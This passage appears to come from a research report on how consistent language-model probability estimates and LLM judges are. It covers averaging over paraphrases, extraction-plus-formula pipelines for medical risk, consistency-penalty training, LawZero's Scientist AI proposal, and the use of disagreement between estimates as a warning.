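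A bias that affects two systems equally cancels out when they are compared, but it still matters when there is a fixed pass mark. In the German benchmark, Mistral Large 3 gave answers an average score of 0.898 for staying faithful to their sources, while GPT-4o mini gave the same answers 0.823. With a pass mark of 0.85, the average answer would pass with Mistral Large 3 and fail with GPT-4o mini. The judges also disagreed about which answers were better. Scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge, so repeating GPT-4o mini's evaluation would not show most of the uncertainty.

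Changing the judge can alter individual verdicts while barely changing the overall score. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall score moved by 0.2 points, but 38% of outcomes changed, about twice as many as in a rerun of GPT-4.1. Rankings can change too. In Ayyagari's test, only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3 235B on Arena-Hard, and all three Claude judges put Qwen first. Gemini may favour its own answers, though the judges may also have differed in how they treated answers cut off by a length limit. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant sign of such favouritism in three other judges.

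A September 2026 experiment in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge's repeatability can differ greatly from its agreement with people. The experiment used two small language models, run locally, as judges to score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.97, which is unusually high for ratings of text.

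| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average score minus people's average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate. Subtracting 23 points from all its scores would remove the average bias, but Llama would still often rank the answers differently from people. On mathematics questions, its scores barely correlated with the human ones (0.03). Both judges are small and old, and a tiny GPT-2 model wrote all the answers, so these results are weak evidence about current judges.

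Larger models can also be consistent without being accurate. In the study by Stadler and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave identical scores in all five runs with the simplest prompt, but only 59% of them matched the experts' scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, found that most judges were reliable after a single run, but that each had its own tendency to score too strictly or too leniently. It concludes that repeating the runs makes a score more precise without removing its bias.

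## What reduces inconsistency, and what it leaves untouched

The simplest remedy for inconsistent estimates is to ask the model several times and average the answers. How much this helps depends on what changes between the queries.

### Averaging over repeats and over wordings

For the hospital's patient with chest tightness, the variance model gave a wording effect with a variance of 0.135 in log-odds and resampling noise with a variance of 0.05. If the hospital averages over w wordings and submits each one r times, the variance of the average is

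0.135 / w + 0.05 / (w × r)

Repeating a single note increases r, which shrinks only the noise. Adding wordings shrinks both terms.

This formula leaves out any error that all the wordings share. Suppose the woman's true risk is 20%, but the model's estimates centre on 13% however the hospital words the note. The shared error is about 0.5 in log-odds, and the typical total error is the square root of the sum of the variance and 0.5². The next table shows what the hospital gets from a total of 12 queries.

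| Queries | Standard deviation | Usual range around 13% | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 note, once | 0.43 | 9% to 19% | 0.66 |
| 1 note, 12 times | 0.37 | 9% to 18% | 0.62 |
| 3 notes, 4 times each | 0.22 | 11% to 16% | 0.55 |
| 6 notes, twice each | 0.16 | 11% to 15% | 0.53 |
| 12 notes, once each | 0.12 | 12% to 15% | 0.52 |

Querying the model twelve times with the same note is hardly better than querying it once, because most of the variance comes from the wording. Using twelve differently worded notes on the same case makes the estimate much steadier, but it settles on 13% rather than 20%.

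The gain from 12 notes also depends on how different they are. If one model writes all of them, they may share a style that shifts every estimate the same way. If half of the wording variance comes from this shared style, the standard deviation for 12 notes is 0.28, slightly higher than the 0.27 for two independent notes submitted six times each. A hospital that can't get independent rewrites should spend less on extra paraphrases.

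By the same calculation, averaging over 12 wordings would cut the typical gap that Potash measured between direct and calculated answers from 0.54 to 0.19 in log-odds for GLM 5.3. The reduction for Gemini 3.8 Flash would be smaller, from 0.57 to 0.32, because more of its gap persists across wordings.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The hospital can average the probabilities, or average their log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. For estimates of 12%, 18% and 9%, the two methods give 13.0% and 12.6%. For estimates of 1% and 30%, they give 15.5% and 6.2%, which fall on opposite sides of the 10% threshold.

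The average of several probability estimates never has a worse Brier score than the separate estimates have on average. Averaging log-odds doesn't guarantee this. It also means that a single estimate of 0% makes the average 0%, even when the others are high, unless the tester first clips the 0% to a small positive value.

Averaging log-odds works better than averaging probabilities for rare events if the model's errors multiply the odds. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and the model is equally likely to triple the odds or divide them by three, so it answers 2.9% or 0.3%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 1.6%, while averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 1%. When the two methods lead to different decisions, the estimates disagree so much that the hospital should re-examine the case before relying on either average.

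### Letting a fixed model compute the risk

Another approach uses the language model only to fill in a fixed list of facts from the note. A rule or a statistical model then computes the risk from that list. Two notes that produce the same list get the same risk, so wording can affect the estimate only by changing what the language model extracts.

Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, built such a system for children with suspected appendicitis. Llama 3.1 8B extracts 36 facts from a note, and a program discards impossible values, such as a temperature of 45°C. XGBoost, a statistical model that combines many small decision trees, then computes the probability of appendicitis. They trained XGBoost on 580 patients from a hospital in Regensburg and tested the system on 202 other patients from that hospital and 301 from Düsseldorf.

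The researchers used a template to turn the patients' tabular records into text, then had Llama rewrite each text as a more natural note. In a check of 31 notes, the rewriting had dropped or changed about 3.4% of the facts. To test the effect of order, they swapped the two halves of each text and had Llama rewrite it again. The reordered notes therefore differ from the originals in wording as well as order, and contain their own rewriting errors.

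For comparison, other language models read the same notes and answered yes or no, so the results concern decisions, not probabilities. The last two columns give the smallest share of decisions that must have changed to produce the published error counts. In Regensburg, for example, the system found 84 of the 86 children with appendicitis from the original notes and all 86 from the reordered ones, while its false alarms rose from 28 to 39, so at least 13 of its 202 decisions changed.

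| System | Accuracy, Regensburg | Accuracy, Düsseldorf | Changed at least, Regensburg | Changed at least, Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction + XGBoost | 85.1% → 80.7% | 80.7% → 76.4% | 6% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% → 62.4% | 70.8% → 79.7% | 12% | 16% |
| o3-pro | 75.2% → 51.5% | 72.4% → 79.4% | 24% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% → 58.4% | 70.4% → 76.1% | 16% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% → 47.5% | 70.8% → 72.1% | 19% | 7% |

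The extraction system has the lowest minimum share in both cities, which suggests that it is more stable. But changes in opposite directions cancel out in these counts, so the true shares could be higher for every system. The paper also gives no results for submitting the same note twice.

Stability did not always bring higher accuracy. Reordering made the other models less accurate in Regensburg and more accurate in Düsseldorf, where GPT-5.5 and o3-pro then beat the extraction system. That system still missed the fewest cases in Düsseldorf, 17 compared with 41 for GPT-5.5, but it wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 54 of the 71 children who did not have it. Its accuracy of 76.4% is the same as diagnosing appendicitis in every child would give. The paper also reports identical results for this system on the original Düsseldorf notes and for a different statistical model that worked from the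 tables, so one set may be a mistake.

### Errors move into extraction

XGBoost was right for 89.5% of the Regensburg test patients when it received the recorded values directly, 85.1% when the values came from the notes, and 80.7% when they came from the reordered notes. The losses must come mainly from writing or reading the notes.

The plausibility check can't catch most of these errors. It rejects a temperature of 45°C, but accepts 38.5°C even if the language model extracted it incorrectly from 37.5°C. The fixed list also leaves out anything its designers did not think of. If the list has one entry for chest pain, "crushing" pain and "mild" pain get the same risk. The estimate is then invariant partly because the system ignores information that a doctor would use.

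A list can also include facts that aren't known in time. One of the 36 facts is the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives, so the system could be less accurate in real use.

A stable estimate can be badly calibrated. In Regensburg, the system's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 17 percentage points on average. Bateni and Abdolali advise doctors to use the probabilities only to rank patients until each hospital has adjusted them to its own data.

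### Asking about unknown facts

Extraction creates another problem when the note omits a fact that the formula needs. *Unknown is not normal* tested a way to handle this for six medical scores, including the HEART score for chest pain, where 0 to 3 points mean low risk and 4 to 6 moderate risk. The language model marks each fact as present, absent or unknown and supplies a supporting quotation. A program rejects any fact whose quotation does not appear in the note, then calculates every score that is still possible.

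Suppose the documented facts give a patient 2 points, and the note has no result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage that adds 0 to 2 points. The score could be from 2 to 4, which includes low and moderate risk, so the program requests the result. If the documented facts gave 0 points, the patient would be at low risk whatever the result, and the program would not request it.

On 1,200 synthetic cases with a simulated doctor who answered perfectly, this method chose the right risk category 99.4% of the time and asked 0.92 questions per case. Asking about every unknown fact was equally accurate but took 1.78 questions. Treating unknown facts as normal lowered accuracy to 91.2%.

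Claude Opus 5.5, which read the notes and chose its own questions, was about as accurate as the program (99.6%) and did better on messy notes. But when the simulated doctor sometimes gave wrong answers or none, Claude committed to a category before the facts had settled it in 2.7% of cases, which the program never did. The study therefore supports separate extraction more for its predictable behaviour than for its accuracy.

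Real notes may leave out many more of the facts needed to categorize a patient. In 584 published case reports, the documented facts were enough to determine the category for only 52% of patients, and for only 13% of those who needed a HEART score. A model that confidently gives every such patient a single number must be filling in missing facts, and the wording of the note may influence how it does so.

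Forecasters can divide the work similarly. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads one piece of evidence at a time and judges how strongly it supports each outcome, without seeing the other evidence. A fixed formula based on Bayes' rule then combines these judgments with a starting probability. The order of the evidence can't affect the formula's result, but the wording of each article can still affect how the model judges it. The system can also repeat each judgment and give the evidence less weight when the repeats disagree. Given the same evidence, it beat a single overall forecast on most measures of accuracy and calibration.

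The formula treats pieces of evidence as independent, so a report covered by two articles would count twice. To prevent this, the system groups articles by source and keeps one from each group, so the forecast depends on how well the language model identifies the sources.

### Training a model to be consistent

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) explains why ordinary training does not make a model give the same estimate for equivalent descriptions. In its example, the training text comes from two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Each writes in a favourite style 60% of the time and in the other author's style otherwise. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 60% in the asserting author's favourite style and 40% in the other. More data would not change this, because the predictions are already perfect.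 Ordinary training scores each text separately and never compares the two estimates.

Consistency training adds this comparison as a penalty. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma 4B on pairs of paraphrased yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p for one question and q for its paraphrase, the penalty is equal to

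½ × (p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q)

The penalty is zero when the probabilities are equal, and about 0.014 for 12% and 18%.

The penalty can be computed from pairs of equivalent questions without knowing the correct answers. But when the researchers trained with this penalty alone, the model learned to answer "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. So they added a second penalty for wrong answers, which requires data with known answers.

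| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases that changed the answer | 14.6% | 4.4% |
| Average gap in log-odds | 1.63 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% |

The fall in accuracy was not statistically significant. On X-rays from another collection, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. This is one of the few experiments that measured probabilities as well as answers, but the model is small and the main test had only 158 questions.

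Dragonevskiy trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to give a statement the same probability whether it was posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian or a true-or-false question in English. The training also rewarded correct answers to factual questions, yet two of the first four runs produced models that were consistent but no better than chance on questions that required a chain of reasoning. Models that failed this way either gave 50% to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

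Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty, which pulls the probabilities of known statements towards the truth, and eight of ten runs passed the test for avoiding this collapse. The average gap between the two formats was 8 percentage points, compared with 23 after training on the facts alone, and accuracy was about the same. With the Brier penalty but no consistency penalty, the gap was 27 points, so the improvement came from the consistency penalty. In a 7-billion-parameter version, one of four runs still collapsed.

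Forcing a model's answers to agree after it has given them can make them less accurate. When Dragonevskiy adjusted the untrained model's probabilities just enough to make them consistent, accuracy rose from 53% to 61% for statements paired with their opposites but fell from 50% to 47% for paraphrases. Using arbitrage to repair forecasts had a similar weakness.

Faulty paraphrases in the training data are a less obvious danger. If some rewritten notes omit the ECG result, the penalty trains the model to give the same estimate with and without it, and so to ignore ECGs. The training data, like the test afterwards, should therefore include pairs in which a relevant fact has changed and the estimate should change.

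Developers also have to decide which differences the model should ignore. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to respond alike to paraphrases. It argues for responding alike to users of different gender or social class only on some requests, because much of a model's usefulness comes from adapting to its users. A patient's sex matters for many diagnoses, so a training penalty that removed its influence everywhere would make medical estimates worse.

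### LawZero's proposal

LawZero, a research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, wants to build consistency into a model from the start. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor that takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Predictor should learn.

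Before training, a program would separate facts from reports of what people said. A measured temperature would enter the data as a fact. "Patient denies smoking" would enter as a record of the patient's statement, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether the patient smokes. This would keep the hint in "denies" that many paraphrases lose.

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and all the data. The penalty must be zero only when every answer matches the posterior. For a hard question, a second component, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that might explain the data, such as "the patient smokes". The Predictor estimates their probabilities and averages its answer over them. Because those probabilities must be consistent with one another, training penalises an explanation that does not support its conclusion.

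A Predictor that reached this target would be coherent but not automatically invariant. Each statement has its own variable, named by its exact wording, so the Predictor must learn from the data that two paraphrases mean the same thing. Bengio and colleagues assume it does and suggest testing this assumption with paraphrases and translations.

The paper presents a formal argument with no experiments, and its claims about accuracy assume unlimited data and computing power. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from March 2026, reported that LawZero was still developing the system and testing it one component at a time. The small experiments on consistency penalties show how easily such a penalty leads to uninformative agreement. LawZero's target would rule that out in principle, since a Predictor that answered 50% to everything would not match the posterior.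 Developers would still need a practical penalty with the same property, and the paper specifies what the penalty must achieve but gives no formula for it.

### Disagreement as a warning

A hospital can also leave the inconsistency in place and use it to decide which patients a doctor should review. When two estimates for a patient are far apart, the hospital knows that at least one is badly wrong, even without knowing the true risk.

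The seven models in Potash's test were less accurate when their direct and calculated answers disagreed, and judges were right more often when swapping two answers did not change their verdict. Both results support using disagreement as a warning that an answer may be wrong. The resulting workload depends on the model. A rule that flagged every gap above 0.5 would have flagged 19% of Gemini's answers in that test and 2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's.

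Answers that pass can still be inaccurate. When the gap was 0.1 or less, the models' direct answers were still off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of this error comes from the difficulty of turning words such as "usually" into numbers.

Checking for disagreement can also miss the errors that matter most. Suppose the hospital submits three notes for each patient, each note once, and asks a doctor to decide whenever the estimates fall on both sides of the 10% threshold. The next table uses the variances from the worked example.

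| Patient | True risk | Model's average estimate | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 12% | 12% | 65% |
| Clear case | 30% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Serious case that the model underestimates | 30% | 5% | 12% |

The warning mostly flags borderline patients, for whom a wrong decision does the least harm. If the model misreads an abnormal ECG in every version of the note, all three estimates usually fall below 10%, no warning appears, and the hospital sends a high-risk patient home. To find such errors, the hospital has to compare estimates with outcomes or have doctors review a random sample of patients whose estimates agree.

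A model can also give consistent estimates because it is overconfident. Dragonevskiy found that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters looked almost perfectly consistent on many tests because it gave probabilities near 0% or 100% to nearly everything. Consistency training can also make disagreement between wordings a weaker warning of error, because the model may learn to give the same wrong estimate for every wording. A hospital that retrains its model this way has to check again whether disagreement still predicts mistakes.

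A system that withholds its estimate also needs a rule for what to do next. If the estimates disagree because a fact is missing, asking for that fact is more useful than sending the whole case to a doctor. When nobody can supply the fact, *Unknown is not normal* recommends assuming the highest risk category that is still possible. With the unreliable simulated doctor, this rule placed 10% to 13% of patients in a category that was too high and at most 0.5% in one that was too low.

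LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system that abstains, returning "noprediction", when releasing an answer would raise the risk of harm too much, for example by helping someone make a toxin. This check would not stop an unreliable estimate of a patient's risk unless the system also predicted that releasing the estimate would cause harm.
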